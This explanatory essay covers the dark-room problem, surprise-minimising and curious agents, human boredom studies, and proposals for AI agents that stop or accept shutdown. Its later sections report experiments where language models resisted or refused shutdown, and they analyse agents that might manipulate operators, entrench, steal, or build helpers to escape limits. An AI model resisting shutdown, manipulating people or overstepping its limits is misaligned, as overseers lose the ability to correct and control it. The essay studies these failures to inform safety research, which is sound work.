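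If only prediction errors matter, hunger doesn't solve the second problem, because correctly predicted hunger gives a person no reason to get up. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, cite the philosopher Colin Klein's point that a person lying in the dark could predict hunger perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

The animal could also change its model instead of leaving. If it estimates the probability of darkness from the share of its past moments spent in the dark, and it has spent 1 of 1,000 moments there, another 1,000 in the dark bring that share to about half. The surprise falls from 10 bits to 1, below the forest's 4. The animal will leave only if this evidence doesn't change its prediction that it will not stay in the dark. Yet people do revise such predictions. Someone who normally drinks when thirsty won't do so after learning that the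 water is unsafe, or during a religious fast.

Sun and Firestone compare the reply with a problem in behaviourism, the theory that reinforcement explains behaviour. When critics asked why people talk to themselves, B. F. Skinner answered that talking to oneself is self-reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that an explanation that fits any behaviour doesn't explain anything. Saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave has the same weakness.

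Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (*Controlled Optimism*, 2020) responded that brains make optimistic predictions, such as that they will have enough glucose even during a famine, and then act to make them true. The brain gives each prediction a level of confidence, called its precision. When a prediction doesn't match what the brain senses, its precision determines whether the brain acts or changes the prediction. For example, a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation of being fed.

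In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the room so that it meets every bodily need, and they doubt that people would stay even then. They also argue that an optimistic prediction is a prediction of what someone wants, so the reply brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to step in, whereas a mechanism that makes predictions come true should lead to more drinking.

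Some defenders of the free-energy principle also reject the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent seeking dark rooms would be acting on an "optimistic" expectation in the same sense. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argues more broadly that solutions based on predictive processing either don't fit the evidence or require calculations no brain could carry out.

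Lundh (2026), reviewing the book *Active Inference*, thinks the dark-room objection fails because people's models include a preference for light, so people in a dark room would first turn on the lamp. But he also thinks that preferences can't be reduced to beliefs. Treating the two as separate helps the theory explain why people leave the room, but it means giving up the claim that prediction is all there is to the mind.

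### Whether avoiding surprise makes an agent curious

Another reply is that leaving the room causes more surprise now but less later. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent minimising surprise over a long period has to learn about its world, and therefore has to be curious. The quantity it minimises is expected free energy, the same score as in the earlier comparison with entropy-seeking agents. One way to write it, slightly simplified, is

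G = expected surprise − expected information gain

Here surprise is measured against the observations the agent prefers, and information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs to improve. Suppose an agent in a dark room can switch on a lamp to see which of two equally likely pictures is on the wall. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.4 to darkness and 0.3 to each picture.

| Choice | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
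|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 1.32 bits | 0 | 1.32 |
| Switch on the lamp for the first time | 1.74 bits | 1 bit | 0.74 |
| Switch it on again later | 1.74 bits | 0 | 1.74 |

An agent that only minimises surprise stays in the dark. With a second term in its objective, it switches on a lamp, looks at a picture and then prefers the dark again. The second term is therefore an information bonus, which fades once the agent has nothing left to learn.

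Even researchers in the same group disagree about whether the theory gives a reason for the curiosity term. Seth and colleagues say it arises naturally from the mathematics rather than being added ad hoc. But in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who also co-wrote *Curious Inferences*, found that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration. Subtracting the expected information gain from that quantity gives expected free energy, so they describe the curiosity term as "present by construction". They proposed instead that an agent minimises the gap between the future it predicts and the future it wants. This objective does yield a curiosity term, but it involves more than avoiding surprise.

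Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, derive the score from a single free-energy formula, but only after adding terms they call epistemic priors to the agent's model. These terms make plans more probable if they lead to informative observations. The researchers report that the terms are necessary and sufficient for the information gathering that distinguishes their agents from standard planners of the same type. So a designer who wants such an agent to be curious still has to add them.

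### Agents trained to avoid surprise

An agent without a drive to act can still be very active if its world keeps changing. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose reward was log p, where p is the probability of the current situation given what the agent had already met in that episode. Familiar situations earned more reward, the reverse of a novelty bonus.

In the game Tetris, falling blocks pile up unless the player clears rows by completing them. The surprise-avoiding agents learned to do this and played almost perfectly, without dying, although they got no reward for the score. Curious agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks and played worse as training went on. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agents learned to dodge fireballs. A surprise-avoiding simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself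 at the edge, while novelty-seeking ones jumped off.

Avoiding surprise can take work. Suppose bad weather gives an agent 2 bits of surprise per step outdoors. Building a shelter takes ten steps, with 3 bits of surprise each, and after that there is no surprise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total discounted surprise is 200 bits if the agent stays outdoors forever and about 29 bits if it builds, so it builds. If the weather never changed, the agent would have no reason to build.

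Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static world their agents may settle into a dull routine, and they expected poor results in most Atari games. The agents also had trouble finding good hiding places. In a haunted house with enemies on one side and a safe room on the other, an agent failed to reach the safe room until the researchers added a visit-count bonus. With the bonus, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for much less later.

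### Why an agent with a task leaves the room

The dark-room problem arises because minimising surprise doesn't favour any particular outcome. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee gets nothing for sitting in the dark, so it leaves without needing an extra reward for moving, provided it knows or can learn that the coffee is elsewhere. An agent that gets zero reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer either leaving or staying.

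In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum reach a similar conclusion about predictive processing. The philosopher David Hume held that people need desires as well as beliefs to motivate action. Junker and colleagues argue that agents minimising expected free energy fit this picture, because they can believe they are in one state while preferring another. The version of the theory that explains action best therefore includes something like desires. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise finds that adding preferences changes the free-energy minimum, because the agent then has to reach the states it prefers as well as fit its beliefs to the world.

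A task can also give an agent a reason to gather information. Nuijten and colleagues tested their method in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue that showed which arm held it. Suppose an ordinary reward-maximiser can enter only one arm, and the reward is worth 1. If it guesses, its expected reward is 0.5. If it first makes a two-step detour to read the cue, it gets about 0.98, assuming a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step. An agent that can plan for what it will learn therefore visits the cue without any bonus for information.

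*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that reward-maximisers also have dark rooms, because an agent that finds a highly rewarding state will try to stay in it. Its example is a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so it can keep washing them. But this robot stays busy, and it dirties the clothes because its designer rewarded the act of washing. A reward for having clean clothes would give it no reason to do so. The example illustrates a badly chosen reward and gives no reason to add a drive to act.

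### Goals that give people something to do

*On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), by Harry Frankfurt, considers why people with plenty of tasks should care about any of them. Philosophers usually say that activities are valuable because they serve our goals. Frankfurt argued that goals can also be useful because of the activity they lead to. Without goals that we value for their own sake, we would have nothing worth doing, which is part of why we need them. A very important goal that requires little of a person may therefore make for a less full life than a less important one that calls for years of varied work.

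Frankfurt saw the urge to avoid boredom as a form of self-preservation, which is more than a dislike of discomfort. In boredom, attention weakens and experience becomes less distinct, and he believed that in the extreme this would end a person's existence as an active self.

People easily confuse a goal with the reason for adopting it. Suppose a researcher has devoted her life to curing a disease, and another laboratory finds the cure. If she wanted only the cure, she has everything she wanted, but if she also wanted a life of absorbing work, she has lost something. Only the desire for absorbing work passes the test for an activity-maintaining objective.

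Games show the same structure more clearly. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but accepts rules against this because they make the game possible. Suits imagined that in a utopia where machines met every need, people would spend their time playing games.

C. Thi Nguyen developed this idea in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Some players care about winning itself. Others, whom he calls striving players, take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, but they still have to try to win. In the party game Twister, the fun comes from falling over, but only if the players are trying to stay up.

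A striving player might value each minute of absorbing play at 1 and winning for its own sake at 0. She would rather play an equal for an hour than beat a beginner in two minutes. Once the game starts, though, her temporary goal is to win, so she takes a winning move when she sees one. Like a chess program's goal, this gives her no reason to prolong the game. Her lasting preference for the struggle is activity-maintaining, and it affects which games she chooses and how often she plays.

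People can drop some of these goals at will, but not others. Nguyen calls the goals of a game disposable, since most players stop caring about the score when the game ends. But he also warns of value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a richer aim. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about the step count instead. Frankfurt's final ends are even harder to drop if, as he thought, people often can't help what they care about. A designer can make a machine's goals disposable too by giving it one task at a time and no lasting preference for having tasks.

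### Boredom as one value among many

In his essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an efficient reward-maximiser would not need boredom. It would explore only as long as the information was useful, then repeat the best thing it had found. He defends boredom because novelty is one part of what people value, and they would think it a terrible waste if the future consisted of one excellent experience repeated forever. In his view, a powerful AI would need to respect this taste for novelty when shaping their future.

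A simple case shows the kind of exploration he means. An agent has two levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second is equally likely to always give 1 or always give 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pulling the first lever forever is worth 50. Trying the second is worth 100 if it is good and 49.5 if it is bad, since the agent can then switch back to the first. The average is about 75, so the agent tries the second lever once and never needs to explore again. Its reward gives it no reason to tire of the better lever, as a person might.

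*Against Against Boredom*, a forum post, offers a different model, in which an agent tries to increase the number of future states it can reach. The agent feels pleasure when that number rises and pain when it falls. Once it can do no better, the number stops changing and the agent feels neither. The post treats boredom as a negative constant added to the agent's reward, so that the agent feels pain even when the number stays the same. It suggests that this might push the agent out of a position that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

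Like any other fixed penalty per step, the constant doesn't make new places more valuable. It could still help the agent explore during learning. If the agent starts by assuming that untried actions are worth zero, each action it tries looks worse than that, so it moves on to the next. This effect wears off once it has tried every action.

### How people respond to idleness

The evidence that people dislike doing nothing is fairly good, but it doesn't suggest a simple urge to act. In *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (2010), Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang gave 98 students a survey and then had them wait 15 minutes for the next one. The students could hand in the first survey nearby and sit idle, or spend the time walking to hand it in at a distant spot. They got a chocolate at either place.

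When both places offered the same chocolate, 32% of the students walked. When they offered different but about equally popular kinds, 59% did. Those who walked felt happier afterwards than those who waited. In a version that gave people no choice, those who were busy were also happier, so the result wasn't just due to cheerful people choosing to walk.

Most of the students sat still unless they had a reason to walk, even a flimsy one, whereas an agent with a penalty for standing idle would have walked in both conditions. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people dread idleness but need a justification for being busy, and suggest that many of the goals people pursue may be such justifications. This suggestion is close to Frankfurt's view, but a choice between two chocolates is weak evidence about why people pursue larger goals in their lives.

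In the studies reported in *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with only their thoughts. In the best-known study, participants first tried a mild electric shock, then spent 15 minutes alone with a button they could press to shock themselves again. The main analysis covered the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid another shock.

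| Participants | Gave themselves at least one shock |
|---|---|
| Men | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Women | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| All | 18 of 42 (43%) |

One man pressed the button 190 times, but most of the others who pressed it did so only a few times. A single press could have come from curiosity about the only object of interest in the room. More than half of the participants never pressed it, and in several of the other studies about half rated their enjoyment above the middle of the scale. The group was small, and there was no comparison group with something else to do.

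Later studies support parts of the result. Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues (2016), in *Self-inflicted pain out of boredom*, showed 69 people a boring, sad or neutral film for an hour and let them shock themselves. Those who saw the boring film gave themselves more and stronger shocks. This makes it more likely that boredom contributed to the earlier result, although watching a dull film isn't the same as being alone with one's thoughts. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2019) repeated another of Wilson's comparisons, which didn't involve shocks, with 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, people enjoyed activities such as reading or watching television more than trying to think pleasant thoughts.

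### From human boredom to machines

These findings concern animals that evolved to look after themselves. People have to find food, friends and a way to live even when nobody tells them what to do, and boredom may help by making it unpleasant to sit still for too long. A machine whose users choose its tasks doesn't have that problem. It can wait between tasks, and waiting is no worse for it than working unless its designers have given it something like boredom.

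The strongest argument for a drive to act comes from learning. Agents did far better at Montezuma's Revenge with a novelty bonus than without one, because an agent that rarely finds a reward has little to learn from. This is a reason to have agents explore during training, or when a task requires information, but not a reason to make the finished agent value exploration for its own sake.

A machine that had to choose its own projects for years would be a harder case. It would need some way to decide what was worth doing, but an ordinary preference about outcomes could do that too. If it wanted fewer people to have malaria, it could look for useful projects until there was no malaria left, and then stop.

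## Agents designed to stop, or not to mind stopping

A machine can wait between tasks without a drive to act, but it still needs a goal that makes it do useful work and lets it stop. An agent rewarded for relative entropy has no incentive to avoid being off, but it also does nothing useful. Researchers have proposed giving agents tasks that end, making shutdown their goal, making them ignore how long they will run, or building systems that only answer questions. These designs differ in what happens when the work is done, when somebody interrupts it, and when there is no work.

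### Tasks with an end

The robot described earlier, which gets a reward of 10 for delivering coffee, has no reason to stay active after the delivery. But idling and pacing both earn it 0, so it has no reason to keep still either. A penalty of 0.01 for every action except idling makes idling the best choice after the delivery, and is too small to stop the robot from making the delivery. The penalty has to exempt idling, because a robot that lost 0.01 at every time step would do better by switching itself off.

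An agent may also keep working because it isn't sure that it has finished. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making them, it still sees a small chance that it has failed, and it can always reduce that chance by making more. The paper calls this entrenchment. It can arise when an agent maximises expected reward, never treats success as certain, and values nothing except reaching its goal. A goal of exactly a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make extra ones, but the agent may still count them again and again. A deadline helps more, unless the agent is unsure of the time.

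A penalty for each action also limits entrenchment. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, there is a 1% chance of a miscount, and each recount would correct nine out of ten remaining miscounts. The first recount adds 0.009 to the expected reward, and the second adds 0.0009. Without a penalty, the agent recounts forever. With a penalty of 0.001 per recount, it recounts once and stops.

*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) describes a larger system built from bounded tasks. One AI service might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leaving instructions for later steps. Each service could still pursue a goal, but only in the short term. The plan may cover years, though, so limiting each service doesn't necessarily limit what they do together.

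Giving a task an end also doesn't help when people want to stop the agent before it finishes, because it still has reward to gain. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, a script was set to shut models down partway through a list of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

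Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system also eliminated it. If the models had been trying to stay on, this message should have increased their resistance. Unclear instructions and an unfinished task therefore explain these results better than a wish to stay on.

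Newer models also sometimes refuse to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, mostly on programming tasks. Agents that did not comply gave reasons such as the importance of the task and doubts about the authority behind the request. An agent could refuse for either reason without having a drive to keep running, although the reason it gives may not be the real cause.

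### Agents whose only goal is shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an agent the single final goal of being shut down. People would block shutdown until the agent had done useful work, because otherwise it would shut down without doing any. The agent described earlier, with an exit and a reward of −0.1 per step, is similar but simpler. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an earlier design of this kind "suicidal", because the agent shuts down immediately if it can.

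Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits:

- Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and reward the agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button.
- An agent that has shut down can't entrench. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because it has to be running to believe anything.
- The goal works as a tripwire. If the button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, an agent that learns to hack will use this skill to open the safe and shut down.

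Designers still have to give the agent the right goal. An agent trained to shut itself down by pressing a button might come to value pressing the button rather than being shut down, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that their agent might resist attempts to change its goal, since a different goal would make shutdown less likely.

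The main objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent, the discount factor is γ = 0.99, and the assigned work takes 100 steps. Doing the work is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Frightening people into switching it off in 10 steps is worth about 0.90, so an agent that can do this will do it instead of the work.

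Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which would leave the agent running with too little computing power to cause trouble. If this delayed the final shutdown by 200 steps, misbehaving would be worth only about 0.12, and the agent would do its work. But the method works only if the operators are willing to wait. They would probably switch the agent off at once if it threatened something serious enough, so an agent that foresaw this would have a reason to make serious threats.

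Goldstein and Robinson also argue that failures would be safe, because the agent would end up shut down and its designers could try again. Their example is an agent that makes disturbing pictures instead of cute ones. The argument is much weaker for an agent whose first attempt to get itself shut down does lasting damage.

### Agents that ignore how long they will run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that neither seek nor resist shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent might prefer a ten-step life with more paperclips to a ten-step life with fewer, but it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step one, however many paperclips each contains.

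Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent that always picks one option over another prefers it, and an agent that picks at random has no preference. In his ice cream example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

In practice, a competent agent sees some chance of every possible length of life whatever it does, so it is always choosing between gambles. Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Similarly, someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream seller's wheel equally won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. With some further conditions, it follows that a POST-agent never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. So POST doesn't mean that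 the agent would resist shutdown half the time, as it might seem to.

In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | If stopped after one step | If stopped after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

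An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A POST-agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives 1 instead of 0 in a short life, and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so the agent allows it.

Sometimes one choice is better in a short life and the other in a long one. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent then picks the option X with the highest value of

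Σ u(X | length)

where u is the value of the option for a given length of life and the sum runs over all possible lengths. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given X, and so would have a reason to change that probability. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die.

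Restricting an agent's preferences to trajectories of the same length (POST) would completely remove the incentive created by a reward for every step survived, because all lives of the same length earn the same reward. Other activity-maintaining objectives would still largely motivate the agent, since two lives of equal length can differ in novelty, entropy or empowerment. A POST-agent with one of those goals could keep acting and gathering resources until somebody stopped it.

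A POST-agent can also be reckless. Thornley imagines one that can earn money for its user by working honestly or by stealing. Working earns $1 now, with a 99% chance that the agent stays on and earns another $100. Stealing earns $2 now, with a 1% chance of the same $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it stays on. Thornley points out that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, which is a good answer when the harm is small and easy to notice.

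The agent would still avoid some dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so a robot hit by a car hasn't been shut down. A rubbish-collecting robot would therefore wait for a gap in the traffic, because if a car disabled it, it would collect less rubbish in the same time before shutdown.

Resistance to shutdown could also return indirectly. An agent might happen to build its factory on top of the only off switch, or it might build a robot in advance that would prevent shutdown only if the agent's earning prospects turned out to be good. In one of Thornley's examples, the robot raises the average earnings of a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves those of a short life unchanged. He argues that such preparations would usually take some resources, which makes them less attractive, and that the agent would have no reason to hide them if hiding them took extra effort.

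### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

To train POST-agents, researchers reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. Suppose each life can earn a reward of 1, but repeating the previous length halves it. An agent that always chooses a long life earns 1.5 over two rounds. One that chooses between two lengths at random repeats itself half the time and earns 1.75 on average. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so choosing at random is the best it can do.

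This worked for simple agents in gridworlds, as Thornley and colleagues found in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex reinforcement learning agents and to two small language models. They then put the language models in a new situation, where a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

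| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fell from 0.62 to 0.30 | Fell from 59% to 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fell from 0.42 to 0.23 | Fell from 53% to 0% |

The second column looks much better than the first, and the difference matters if a model samples its actions. An agent with ten separate chances to influence its shutdown, and a 0.23 probability of taking each one, would take at least one about 93% of the time. The results are encouraging for an early experiment, but they don't show that the agents reliably avoid influencing their shutdown.

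The reinforcement learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with ordinary training, depending on the algorithm. This score compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life, or press a button to extend its life and collect 9. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 9, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5, yet both get a perfect usefulness score. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the loss this score leaves out could be arbitrarily large, and notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

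*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also questions whether agents need to be neutral. A dog may want to eat something off the ground but drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue until somebody asks it to stop, and then treat the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 and a disaster is worth −1,000. If the agent thinks a disaster has a 0.1% chance, continuing is worth 9. If the request raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −40, so it stops. This works only if the agent cares about the disaster and trusts the person who asks. Thornley intends his proposal as a further safeguard in case training fails to produce such an agent.

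### Systems that only answer questions

The most radical design aims to eliminate the agent's goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Of the three ingredients of agency the paper identifies, Scientist AI keeps intelligence, has much less ability to act in the world, and is meant to have no goals.

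*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say and want instead of imitating them. Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer.

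Suppose people ask a predictor whether a bank will fail, and a prediction of failure could cause a run on the bank. If training rewarded the predictor when its published forecasts came true, it could learn to cause the failures it predicted. Training on a fixed set of past data gives it no such incentive, though it could still forecast the effects of its own answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in training would push it to do so. If a disaster required 20 specific errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. That probability would be far higher if one underlying flaw could cause them all, so the result depends heavily on the assumption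 that dangerous patterns are rare.

The system also has a guardrail that compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures each risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If answering has a 5% chance of causing harm and withholding has a 1% chance, the log-odds differ by about 1.65. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer and could switch to a safe fallback.

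The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the data-labelling system must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* proposed experiments to test the assumptions and described agentic extensions as a current research direction. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

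Extending a system without goals into an agent could bring goals back. Shah considered reasoning systems that only prove or disprove statements, and pointed out that asking one which action would maximise some quantity, then taking that action, produces goal-directed behaviour. A program that did this repeatedly with a predictor would be an agent, even if the predictor had no goals. Bengio and colleagues plan to put any such agency in separate code that people can audit, and to have the guardrail check its actions.

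### Whether doing nothing is safe

In their simplest forms, the four designs behave as follows:

| Design | Task finished | Somebody interrupts | Nothing to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task with a charge for acting | Idles once more checking isn't worth the charge | May resist, because the reward is still to come | Idles |
| Shutdown-seeking agent | Shuts down as soon as it can | Cooperates if this leads to shutdown | Looks for a way to shut down |
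| POST-agent | Depends on its other goals | Won't pay to prevent shutdown | Depends on its other goals |
| Predictor without goals | Returns an answer | Has no stake in continuing | Waits for a question |

Stopping is safe only if the world is safe without the agent's help. A robot that has delivered its coffee can stop without causing harm, but a car on a motorway at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres per second, so it may crash if its controller suddenly stops steering.

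Suppose a surgical robot has opened a wound when somebody tells it to stop. Stopping at once has a 20% chance of seriously harming the patient, while closing the wound first has a 1% chance. The designer should therefore define stopping as reaching a safe state and then shutting down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* allows for this by making the right response to a shutdown request depend on the circumstances.

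A penalty for acting makes this problem worse unless the reward also counts harm to the patient. A shutdown-seeking agent would have a reason to cut its own power immediately. A POST-agent could close the wound if its other goals included the patient's welfare and the shutdown procedure left enough time. The Scientist AI's guardrail handles the example well if its predictions are accurate, because it compares the predicted harm from acting with the predicted harm from abstaining. With the same figures, the log-odds of harm are about 3.2 lower for closing the wound than for doing nothing, so the guardrail would allow it.

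Giving an agent time to finish safely also gives it a chance to delay stopping. An agent trying to complete its task could describe the remaining work as a safety measure. A fixed time limit, or a separate system that takes over the controls, would reduce this risk.

### Whether capable agents can be lazy

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that these difficulties become much worse as AI gets more capable. Even a lazy person who seems safe may have large wishes that they could fulfil with little effort, given enough intelligence and resources. A lazy agent might also build a hard-working one to do its job. Developers could penalise AIs during training for trying too hard, but the article predicts that this would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail in a superintelligence. It also predicts that companies will avoid such training because lazy AI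 is less profitable.

Delegation could defeat laziness in an agent that is penalized for each action. Suppose a job takes 100 actions and building a helper takes 20. At 0.01 per action, the agent's penalty is 1 for doing the job and 0.2 for building the helper, so it builds the helper. If the helper's 100 actions also count against the agent, the penalty for delegating rises to 1.2 and the agent does the job itself. But counting the helper's actions works only if the designer can track everything the agent sets in motion.

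Thornley partly answers this for POST-agents. The easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would also be neutral about shutdown. Building a different kind of agent would probably require a training process, which people could notice, and the first agent would face its own problem of aligning the new one. Goldstein and Robinson likewise expect a shutdown-seeking agent to worry about building helpers with the wrong goals. Both answers are weak if the agent can easily hire or instruct an existing system.

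Current models offer some evidence that an AI can be both capable and ready to stop. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, often ended its turn on the simulated island. But the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It* is about far more capable systems, so this evidence can't test it.

The researcher Wei Dai made a similar economic objection in reply to Shah, arguing that goal-directed agents are efficient without extra design work, so competition may push developers of other systems back towards them. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped that developers could be convinced of this. He acknowledged that they might still build such systems because they underestimated the danger or were racing one another.

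The objection is strongest against agents that give up early, since customers pay for finished work and developers already train agents to persist. It is much weaker against agents that work hard and then stop, because keeping an agent running after it has delivered the result costs money for electricity and computing time.
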